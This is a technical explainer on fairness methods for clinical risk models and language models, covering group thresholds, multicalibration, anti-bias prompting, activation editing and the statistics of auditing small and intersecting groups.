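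Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum-performance targets, such as a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group. Making results worse for a better-off group does not help meet such a target. On income data, they raised the minimum share of each group that the model had to predict as high earners. The share for women rose until it matched the share for men, which did not fall. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary demographic parity at the same gap between men and women.

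The screening model already meets a target of at least 80% sensitivity and at most 20% false positives, so group B would keep its lower rate of false alarms. If the hospital lowered the limit on false positives to 15%, group A could meet it only by losing a quarter of its flags, which would reduce its sensitivity to 60%, because setting a target doesn't make the model more informative. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that "levelling up" doesn't specify which quantity needs a minimum, so someone still has to choose that quantity.

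Another option is to minimise the error of the worst-off group, as group DRO does during training. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out that a developer could produce an equal-error model by minimising the worst group's error and then adding errors to the other groups. The screening model makes errors on 20% of patients in A and 10% in B, so if A's rate cannot fall, equal error rates would require 100 extra errors in B. A worst-group objective would not require those extra errors. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) also minimises the second-worst group's error once the worst group's error is as low as possible, then the third-worst group's, and so on.

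Worst-group objectives use group averages, which can hide individuals who are much worse off than the rest of their group. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, notes that ordinary training sometimes already achieves the lowest possible error for the worst-off group, in which case a worst-group objective changes nothing. The objective can still have an effect if the groups also depend on the outcome, for example with ill women and healthy women as separate groups.

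The hospital can also spend more on the group the model serves worse. Suppose it gave the 320 flagged patients in group A a second, harmless test before any invasive follow-up. If that test correctly cleared 89 of the 160 healthy patients and none of the ill ones, A's false positive rate would fall to 8.9%, the same as B's. Both groups would keep their 80% sensitivity, and nobody would be worse off. When the problem is missed cases, Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly recommend flagging more people in the disadvantaged group and paying for the additional follow-up. Spending more is the best of the alternatives when a suitable test exists and the hospital can afford it.

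### How post-processing compares with other methods

Researchers long assumed that more complex methods would work better than adjusting thresholds. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested this on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage, and each had 0.6 to 2.3 million records from four racial groups. The study compared 20 methods: four ordinary types of model and 16 combinations of a model with a pre-processing or in-processing method, such as exponentiated gradient. Training each one with 50 random settings produced 1,000 models per task. Additional experiments brought the total to 11,000 models.

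They identified two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers often required exact equality from post-processing but only approximate equality from its competitors. They also started from models of different quality, so a method could look better only because its underlying model was better. To correct for the second flaw, Cruz and Hardt used a step they call unprocessing:

1. Take each trained model, including those trained for fairness, and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
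2. Select the model with the highest accuracy after this step.
3. Adjust that one model's thresholds to reach each permitted gap in sensitivity and false positive rate.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

On all five tasks, this single model with adjusted thresholds was at least as accurate as every other model at every gap size, within the margin of error. The gaps were large before adjustment; on the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points across the four groups. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

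The study still suggests that using fairness methods in training sometimes produces better risk scores, since the selected model came from a combination that included one on three of the five tasks. An earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the overall result. It shows that post-processing is close to optimal when the scores are close to the best possible risk estimates, which modern models can probably achieve on large tables of data.

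The result is less certain to hold for clinical models. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They report that results on a sixth dataset, from a survey of health care use, matched their main findings, but survey data differ from hospital records. Their samples were also far larger than most hospitals have. If a sample contains only 100 ill patients from group B, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so thresholds that equalize sensitivity between groups in the sample may not do so in use.

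Later comparisons mostly agree. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that in-processing could be more accurate but in most cases could not reach the same level of fairness as post-processing. *Where to Intervene?* tested methods on synthetic records with privacy protection and found that reject-option adjustment and the equalized-odds method gave the best trade-offs. A variant that tries to preserve calibration was much less reliable.

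Cruz and Hardt also released software that lets users choose how large a gap to allow between groups, which can reduce levelling down. If the screening model's rates could differ between groups by up to 5 points, group B would have 55 extra false alarms instead of 100, and its sensitivity would rise slightly to 81%.

### Correcting errors in many subgroups

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are ways to find subgroups whose predictions are wrong and correct those predictions, rather than to equalise error rates. A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction is close to the actual rate of illness in every subgroup that a chosen type of test can identify. These subgroups can overlap, and one might be women over 70 with diabetes.

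Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, achieve this with a repeated audit:

1. Collect a small set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Train a simple second model, the auditor, to predict the first model's errors from the cases' features.
3. If the auditor finds a pattern, shift the predictions to reduce those errors.
4. Repeat with fresh cases until the auditor finds no pattern above a set tolerance.

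They applied the method to a model that classified faces as male or female, using 855 photographs for the audit and 415 for the test. The auditor was not given anyone's race or sex. The table compares the resulting error rates with those after retraining part of the model, which requires access to its internals.

| Group | Original model | After multiaccuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
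| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Kim and colleagues call one of the method's guarantees "do no harm", but it allows a subgroup's error rate to rise to three times its original value plus a margin. On a second set of photographs, the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, while the rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%.

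Multicalibration is stricter, because it requires calibration within each subgroup at every level of risk. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define it as follows, for every subgroup S, every score v and a tolerance α:

|average true risk of the people in S who score v − v| ≤ α

Suppose 200 women over 75 have scores of about 20%, but 60 of them, or 30%, are ill. The method raises their scores by 10 percentage points. This may upset the calibration of a larger group that includes them, such as all women with scores near 30%, so the method rechecks every group and keeps correcting scores until no group is off by more than α. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes software that stores these corrections as a list and applies them to new patients in the same order.

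These corrections do not reduce overall accuracy, measured by squared error, and they do not require making one group's predictions worse to match another's. But they leave sensitivity unequal when risk is distributed differently across groups. They also rely on recorded outcomes, so a multicalibrated model reproduces any underdiagnosis in the records.

Corrections can also fit noise in small subgroups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* set a tolerance of 1 percentage point and ignored only groups smaller than 0.1% of the sample. In a sample of 100,000 patients, a group of just 100 could therefore be corrected. If that group's true risk were 20%, its observed rate would typically be off by about 4 points through chance alone.

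Many models may not need multicalibration post-processing. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran 40,000 experiments with 10 models on 8 datasets and found that already well-calibrated models gained little. Holding back data for the corrections also leaves less for training. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), ordinary calibration gives better results across subgroups on some tasks than splitting the data this way. It therefore makes sense to try ordinary calibration first and check the subgroups afterwards.

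### When a group threshold is lawful or clinically defensible

A threshold that depends on a patient's race or sex may be illegal even if it is meant to help. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), a technical paper, says that in many regulated fields such thresholds are unlawful disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic). Its method therefore uses one threshold for everyone, although separate thresholds could give a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that the American doctrine requires an intention to discriminate, whereas the European Union's rule on direct discrimination depends on the grounds for a decision. A group threshold is deliberate and makes the group an explicit ground, so it could be challenged under either. A hospital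 needs legal advice on the specific attribute and on what happens to flagged patients.

The clinical case for group-specific thresholds is strongest when the same score corresponds to different true risks in different groups. If a heart disease model predicts only two-thirds of the true risk for one group, lowering that group's treatment threshold from 7.5% to 5% would result in everyone being treated at the same true risk. Recalibrating the group's scores would have the same effect and would also show the doctor the correct risk.

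Using a different threshold for one group can also make sense when the treatment's benefits or harms differ between groups, or when the model is useful over a different range of scores. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* studied a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. For patients with previous opioid exposure, the model became clinically useful only at a threshold of about 50%, much higher than for other patients. A threshold based on medical history is easier to defend than one based on race.

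A group threshold that overrides accurate risk estimates is much harder to justify. In the example of groups C and D, flagging only the patients with a 40% risk gives a sensitivity of 84% in C and 47% in D. To raise D's sensitivity to 84%, the clinic would also have to flag about 630 of the 900 patients in D with a 5% risk, chosen at random. About 32 of them would be ill, and the other 600 or so would have a needless follow-up that patients in C with the same risk would avoid.

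## Debiasing language models

The methods described so far adjust a model that scores people on one known outcome. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picking one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in very large collections of text. Then, in a stage known as alignment, they train it further on selected examples so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers.

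### Why classifier methods do not carry over directly

Reweighing needs a group and a label for every training record, and most of the text used to train language models has neither. Deleting the protected attribute is hard too, because a résumé can reveal sex or race through a name, a pronoun, a college or a hobby. Fairness penalties require retraining, and only the developer can retrain a commercial model.

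Of the debiasing methods used on other models, setting a separate threshold for each group works best with language models. When the model must answer yes or no, the probability of "yes" serves as a score, and a user who can see it could set a threshold for each group. But that probability depends on the wording of the prompt, so a new prompt needs new thresholds. When the model writes a paragraph of text instead, there is no such score to adjust.

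Methods that remove group information from a representation also need to be adapted for models that generate text. Karvonen and Marks (2025) note in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that earlier methods mostly worked on a single summary vector for each text and relied on detailed labels. A model that generates text has separate internal vectors for each token, and labels for individual tokens rarely exist.

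Free-form output also makes bias harder to measure. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write programs that score job applicants, college applicants or patients awaiting treatment. Because the output was code, the researchers could search it for rules that give points to a group, such as men. When the models wrote code without reasoning first, 64% of the programs contained such a rule, as did 81% of those for the medical tasks. Even this search misses programs that use a proxy for the group, and ordinary prose contains no explicit rules to search for.

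Many researchers therefore return to yes-or-no decisions and use a counterfactual swap, which changes only the person's group in a text and compares the model's outputs. In hiring, for example, they submit the same résumé under different names. The test doesn't require a record of who would have done the job well, but without one it cannot show whether the decisions were right.

### Anti-bias prompts

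The easiest fix is to add an instruction such as "do not discriminate" to the prompt. This appeared to work in early hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks checked whether it still worked when the prompt looked more like real recruitment.

They used about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. The main models were three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with downloadable weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 12B and 27B, where B means billion weights). Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another also said not to favour historically disadvantaged groups, and the longest was several paragraphs on equal treatment.

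With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between groups was close to zero. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. With details about Meta, Mistral's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points, and the commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and some single combinations reached 15 points.

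Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's careers page contains passages about diversity, but removing them left gaps of similar size.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before deciding removed the gap when the prompt included Meta's details, but the gap returned when the prompt also called for the top 10%. The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one candidate for transferable skills and rejected another with the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

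Very small models can fail more dramatically. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two of them made-up university and job applications. Their bias score measures how much decisions on identical profiles vary across names from four racial groups, from 0 (no variation) to 50. On admissions, Gemma 2B scored 13.5. An instruction not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised it to 23.1. The score is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate. A sentence rejecting affirmative action brought Gemma's score down to 0, but only because the model then rejected everyone, and the basic instruction made Llama 3.2 3B accept almost everyone.

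Newer and larger models still show bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated 60 Japanese résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, a small but consistent gap. Telling the models to ignore name and gender did not meaningfully change the gap, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of it.

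Removing names works less well when other clues remain. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés designed around Singapore's population and still found hiring gaps. The résumés revealed ethnicity through languages and gender through hobbies. Anonymising can also lead a model to refuse requests. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests after a privacy filter had replaced the names with a placeholder.

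In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked whether prompts can stop a model's existing biases from carrying over into a task. Their main test uses sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must choose which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They first had the model continue the text, then repeated the test with a task prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models.

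This correlation shows that the same occupations kept their male or female lean, but the lean could still have weakened. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a plain task prompt, a useful reduction, even though the correlation was still 0.94.

The debiasing prompts had mixed results on both measures. The table shows them for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original bias |
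|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Ask the model to explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Ask the model to reconsider its answer | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Reason with neutral placeholders, then restore the original terms | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| State the opposite stereotypes as true of most people | 9.3% | −0.47 |

The placeholder method was by far the best here, but it left the correlation at 0.88 or above in the other three models. Stating opposite stereotypes partly reversed the original pattern, which is not clearly fairer. No prompt worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

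In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, Cotta and Maddison (2025) argue that a general instruction to be fair relies on the model's implicit understanding of bias. Their prompts instead state explicitly which differences should not affect a prediction, and they consistently reduced bias in leading models on several benchmarks. The failures above may therefore be due more to vague appeals to fairness than to prompting in general. But nobody has reported testing these structured prompts against Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring details.

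### Counterfactual data augmentation and fine-tuning

In counterfactual data augmentation, the developer adds a copy of each example to the training text, swapping the words that indicate the group and keeping the answer the same. If a qualified woman gets an interview in the original example, a man with the same qualifications gets one in the copy. In the combined data, sex no longer predicts who gets an interview.

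The swap must produce plausible text, but a note about a pregnant woman has no simple male version, and in many languages adjectives and verbs must change along with the pronoun. Like reweighing, the method also erases real differences between groups.

Equal treatment on average does not guarantee equal treatment of each person. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 candidates for interview when their résumés carry male names, and 50 when the same résumés carry female names. If 10 of the résumés succeed only with a male name and another 10 only with a female name, the interview rates are equal, but changing the name would change the outcome for 20 candidates. Cotta and Maddison show that a naive use of augmentation fails to meet requirements for equal treatment at the individual level.

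Developers usually apply such examples through fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) warns that debiasing can weaken a model's unrelated abilities and, when done aggressively, make it lose knowledge from its original training.

Fine-tuning may also introduce some of the bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models' simulated hiring decisions before and after alignment. Before alignment, the models selected women about 3% more often than men with identical qualifications, and afterwards about 13% more often. The penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to about 8%. Across all the aligned models in the study, Black candidates also had an advantage over white ones, which matches the direction of the gaps Karvonen and Marks found.

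Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice of training examples explains part of this pattern. In the public alignment data for the Olmo 3 model family, examples that support a group's equal standing covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. They did not retrain a model with more examples about disability, so the explanation remains untested. Still, anyone who fine-tunes a model against one bias should also test it for bias against groups that the examples leave out.

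A newer approach teaches the model a procedure for handling stereotypes. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, describes a person who contradicts it and adds concrete details about that person. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 500 such examples and 100 ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning alone reduced bias modestly and inconsistently. Having the model revise its first answer by the same steps worked best, with or without fine-tuning, and did not reduce its accuracy on reasoning tests.

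### Activation editing

Activation editing changes a model's internal numbers while it runs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of activations, so moving an activation along that direction makes the text register as more male or female.

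Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that at one layer the average activation is (5, 5) for texts about men and (2, 1) for texts about women.

1. Find the direction. The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the gender direction u = (0.6, 0.8).
2. Find the neutral point. An activation's position along u is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The average for men is at 7 and the average for women is at 2, so the midpoint is 4.5.
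3. Locate the new text. Suppose a résumé has the activation (9, 2) with a man's name and (6, −2) with a woman's name. Their positions along u are also 7 and 2.
4. Move both to the midpoint. Subtracting 2.5 × u, which is (1.5, 2), from the first activation and adding it to the second turns both into (7.5, 0).

In general, with b as the midpoint:

new activation = old activation − (position along u − b) × u

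In the example, the two activations differ only along u, so after the edit the later layers receive the same numbers whichever name is on the résumé. The edit does not change information at right angles to u, which might include the candidate's experience. In a real model, a name can also change the activation in other directions, and the edit leaves those differences in place.

Karvonen and Marks used this method, known as affine concept editing, for race and gender at every layer and every token. They also divided each number in the difference by its standard deviation before setting the direction's length in step 1, so that numbers that vary a lot do not dominate. A simpler method, ablation, moves the position to 0 instead of the midpoint. In the example, it would turn (9, 2) into (4.8, −3.6), a much larger change. Ablation worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable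 to give valid answers.

Editing requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers applied it only to the four downloadable models. It reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all, even with the details that had made the anti-bias prompts fail. It also worked when the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a predominantly white university. The race direction came from a separate set of short, artificial texts, so this result suggests the direction captured more than a list of names.

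The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic hiring prompts.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Candidates accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

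Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that is hard to reconcile with the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's rate. If two groups of equal size are 12 points apart, accepting more of the group with the lower rate until the gap closes raises the average by only 6 points. The edit probably changed other decisions too, and the study did not measure whether those decisions got better or worse. Mistral accepted fewer candidates overall, so its gap may have closed partly through levelling down.

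Editing a model's internal signals affects its decisions indirectly. *DSO* (2025) reports that existing editing methods struggle to equalise outcomes across groups, and proposes using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose the edit that does this best. Conversely, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, although the internal signals that influence hiring did differ. Equal rates on one prompt may therefore hide a difference that another prompt reveals, as the realistic details did for Karvonen and Marks.

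### Whether a fix works beyond its original setting

Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred from artificial texts to real résumés. Nguyen and Tan had less success with transfer. They searched for a "race subspace", a set of several hundred directions, by looking for numbers that would change the model's decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name. They then replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average over all races. This cut Gemma 2B's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 on the admissions task they had used to find the subspace. The table shows the results of applying the admissions subspace elsewhere.

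| New setting | Bias score before and after | Side effect or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3, 2.7 | Acceptance rose by 4 points |
| Applicant's details in a list instead of a sentence | 9.5, 3.1 | Acceptance fell from 41% to 4% |
| Race stated instead of implied by a name | 22.3, 4.8 | Averaging the whole activation did about as well (5.1) |

The fix transferred to a different task but not to a different layout. In Llama 3.2 3B, it did not transfer to any of the new settings.

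Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks got better transfer. Their models were at least four times as large, and they edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. A single direction calculated from averages is also less able to overfit to one prompt than a trained subspace with hundreds of dimensions. No experiment has separated these explanations, so a developer should test an edit again after any change to the prompt, even one that only affects its format.

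Two studies from 2026 found that training a language model to reduce one kind of bias can also reduce others. When Raj and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples about gender alone, bias on other dimensions fell by up to 14.8%. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice and sentence-comparison benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model now processes social information differently or has become better at producing answers that score well on these benchmarks.

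Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether their debiasing method, ProbeDebias, transfers to new coding tasks. The method works on models that write out their reasoning before the code. It adds a sentence stating that the reasoning is biased and measures how easily the model predicts that sentence. If the sentence is easy to predict, another model rewrites the reasoning without the bias, and the original model writes the code from the new version.

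On the benchmark used to develop it, ProbeDebias cut the share of biased programs from 58% to 9% for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On 32 tasks from another source, with new subjects such as housing and new attributes such as religion, the share for the same model fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%. That is 18 fewer biased programs out of 320, a difference that chance alone could produce if the programs before and after are treated as independent samples. The result is weak evidence that the method transfers to new tasks, but much stronger evidence that success on a method's own benchmark can greatly overstate its effect elsewhere.

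### Making a model more aware of race

All the edits above remove or neutralise information about the group. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reduced bias by doing the opposite in *Aligned but Blind*. They gave Llama 3 models word-association tasks, such as pairing "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word 50% of the time. Llama 3 70B did so 64% of the time before alignment and 91% afterwards, even though alignment had made it far less likely to agree with openly racist statements.

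The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of "black" and "white". When they examined the activations in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they found that the aligned model represented the words mainly as colours in these tasks. The words therefore did not trigger its safety training against racial stereotypes, and the negative associations of "black" remained.

They tested this explanation by strengthening the two words' racial meaning. When they replaced the words' activations with activations from a text clearly about race, biased pairings in the 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms reduced biased pairings to 42.4%, slightly below the unbiased 50%. The fine-tuned model also agreed with fewer openly biased statements. But when they fine-tuned all its layers, it failed to give a clear answer 17% of the time, compared with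 4% when they fine-tuned only the early layers and 1% before fine-tuning.

The two approaches may be fixing different problems. In the hiring tests, a name makes race or gender clear and the model's decision depends on it, so removing the signal helps. In the word-association task, the model does not represent race, so there is little to remove. One of Sun, Mao and colleagues' results supports this reading. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, well below 50%. Once race was clear, the bias went against the stereotype, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

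If that is right, alignment trains a response that works only when the model recognises race. The model would still produce stereotypes when it doesn't recognise race, and could overcorrect when it does. None of these studies tested this by applying both edits to the same model on both tasks. If the explanation holds, removing the race direction should change little in the word-association task, and strengthening it should widen the gap in hiring.

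Until someone does, the choice depends on whether the group is relevant to the task. An employer rarely has a reason to let a model use a candidate's sex. A clinical model may need the patient's sex to interpret a haemoglobin result, even when sex should have no effect on how urgently the patient is seen. Removing the concept of sex from every layer could therefore make triage fairer but cause the model to misinterpret the blood test.

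## Testing whether a fix worked

A fix can narrow a gap on its developers' data but leave it unchanged or widen it for new patients. ProbeDebias, for example, removed most of the biased programs on its own benchmark but few on new tasks. A hospital therefore needs a test that can show whether the fix fails on new patients.

### A sound procedure

1. Choose the fairness criterion and the smallest gap that matters before seeing any results. In cancer screening, that gap might be 5 percentage points of sensitivity, or 5 extra missed cancers per 100 ill patients.
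2. Divide the patients into three sets, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Keep each patient's records in one set, and use the test set only once.
3. Tune a model that has no fix as carefully as the model that has one.
4. For both models, report each group's results as well as the gap, with the number of patients and a confidence interval.
5. Accept the fix only if the whole confidence interval for the remaining gap is within the limit from step 1 and no group has become meaningfully worse off.

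Researchers who don't choose a fairness criterion before testing a fix can pick whichever one improved. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training on census data about income. The training cut the gap between the rates at which the model flagged men and women from 18.1 to 4.8 percentage points, but widened the gap in sensitivity from 9.6 to 21.8 points.

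Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 debiasing methods on seven image datasets, two of them medical. One method, DFR, improved results for both groups in all seven datasets on the data used to choose settings, but in only two on the test data.

The baseline was an ordinary model, chosen from many candidates because it did well on both groups. The starting weights and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) affected fairness consistently, and the model's depth mattered less. Most fairness methods did not significantly outperform this tuned baseline.

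The performance gap between groups can't show on its own whether a fix made results better or worse. On a skin-lesion dataset, one fairness penalty narrowed the AUROC gap between age groups from 0.041 to 0.031 by levelling down, meaning that both groups did worse. The worse-served group's AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.826. RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images, raised overall performance on all seven datasets but narrowed the gap on only two. Tan and colleagues recommend such augmentation as a first step, which makes sense if the aim is better results for everyone. A hospital that needs a smaller gap can't rely on it.

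### When one group is small

Suppose a test set contains 20 ill patients from one group and 200 from another, and the model finds 80% of the ill patients in each. The 95% margin of error on the difference in sensitivity is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points

The observed gap is zero, but the true gap could plausibly be 18 points in either direction. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be little evidence of whether the fix worked. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 20 ill patients in the smaller group, so raising the larger group to 2,000 ill patients would still leave a margin of almost 18 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 490 ill patients in each group, or about 4,900 people per group if 10% of patients are ill.

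The formula fails for very small groups. If the model detects all 20 ill patients in a group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although an exact calculation shows that true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing patients from the sample, has the same problem because every redraw also contains only detected patients. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples and proposes a test that adapts to group size.

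Comparing the two models on the same patients helps, because only the patients whose flags changed provide evidence of a difference. Suppose the fixed model finds 3 more of the 20 ill patients and loses none, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95%. Even if the fix made no real difference, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time.

Small samples can reverse the measured direction of a gap. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) describes models that predicted people's occupations. In some samples of 10,000 or 20,000 records, the gender gap in sensitivity for surgeons was the reverse of the usual one. The 10,000-record samples led to only 41 predicted surgeons in the test set. The paper recommends comparing flag rates when data are scarce, because they vary less. But flag rates can't replace sensitivity when the concern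 is missed disease.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that standard measures of calibration error give higher values for smaller groups, even when the predictions are equally well calibrated for every group. These measures add up the differences between predicted and observed risk, and chance makes those differences larger when there are fewer patients. A hospital could therefore find a calibration gap between two groups that is due only to their different sizes.

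### Intersecting groups

A model can perform well on average for women and for Black patients but poorly for Black women, so an audit should also examine combinations of attributes, such as the 40 groups formed by sex, ethnic group and age band in the earlier example.

If true sensitivity is 80% in all 40 groups and the test set includes 20 ill patients from each, the lowest measured sensitivity will average about 59% and the highest about 97%. The audit would therefore show an average gap of about 37 points, even though the model has no true gap. With only two such groups, the average gap from chance would be about 10 points. The gap grows with the number of groups because the lowest and highest results become more extreme.

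Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six common summaries of inequality between groups, including the largest gap and the variance, came out too high. For the variance, they give the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance within groups

In the example with 40 groups, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008. The measured variance will also be about 0.008, so subtracting the sampling variance leaves about zero, which is correct.

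A confidence interval needs a further correction, because bootstrapping adds sampling noise. In simulations where all groups truly had equal results, bootstrap intervals without this second correction never contained the true difference of zero. With it, they contained zero more than 99% of the time. Lum and colleagues then tested a model that predicted income from census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated real differences in sensitivity between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

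*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. If a group's gap is 25 points with a margin of 18, its score is 7. If the gap is 15 points with the same margin, the score is zero. The paper also builds this idea into a training penalty, so that training does not reduce accuracy to correct noise. Small groups have the widest margins, so the score can miss serious harm to them. A hospital should treat a zero as inconclusive and collect more data on any group with a large measured gap.

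Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a hospital tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will appear to have a gap even if none does. The hospital should name in advance the few combinations that matter most, correct for the number of tests, and treat any other finding as a reason to investigate. Leaving small groups out of the audit would avoid the statistical problem, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise the people in them.

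### How often fixes succeed outside medicine

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 versions of debiasing methods on eight prediction tasks with seven types of model, repeating each experiment 50 times. Averaged over four measures, the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases. They significantly narrowed the gap in flag rates in 59% of cases, but the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. They significantly reduced accuracy in 66% of cases. In a quarter of individual runs, both fairness and performance got worse.

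No method was best everywhere. Reweighing achieved a good balance of fairness and performance most often, in 77% of runs. Results were worst on the dataset with the rarest positive outcome, which is a bad sign for medicine because many diseases are even rarer. The 46% may also overstate the benefit, since with 50 repeats even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues judged that balance by comparing each method with a deliberately crude one called Fairea. It replaces a random share of the model's predictions with the most common outcome, which narrows the gap between groups by making the model less useful. A real fix should do better than Fairea. In the screening example, replacing half of all predictions with "healthy" would halve the gap in flag rates from 16 to 8 percentage points. Accuracy would stay at 85%, because the model would make one fewer false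 alarm for each additional case it missed. But missed cases would rise from 60 to 180. A developer who reported only accuracy and flag rates could present this as a fix with no drawbacks.

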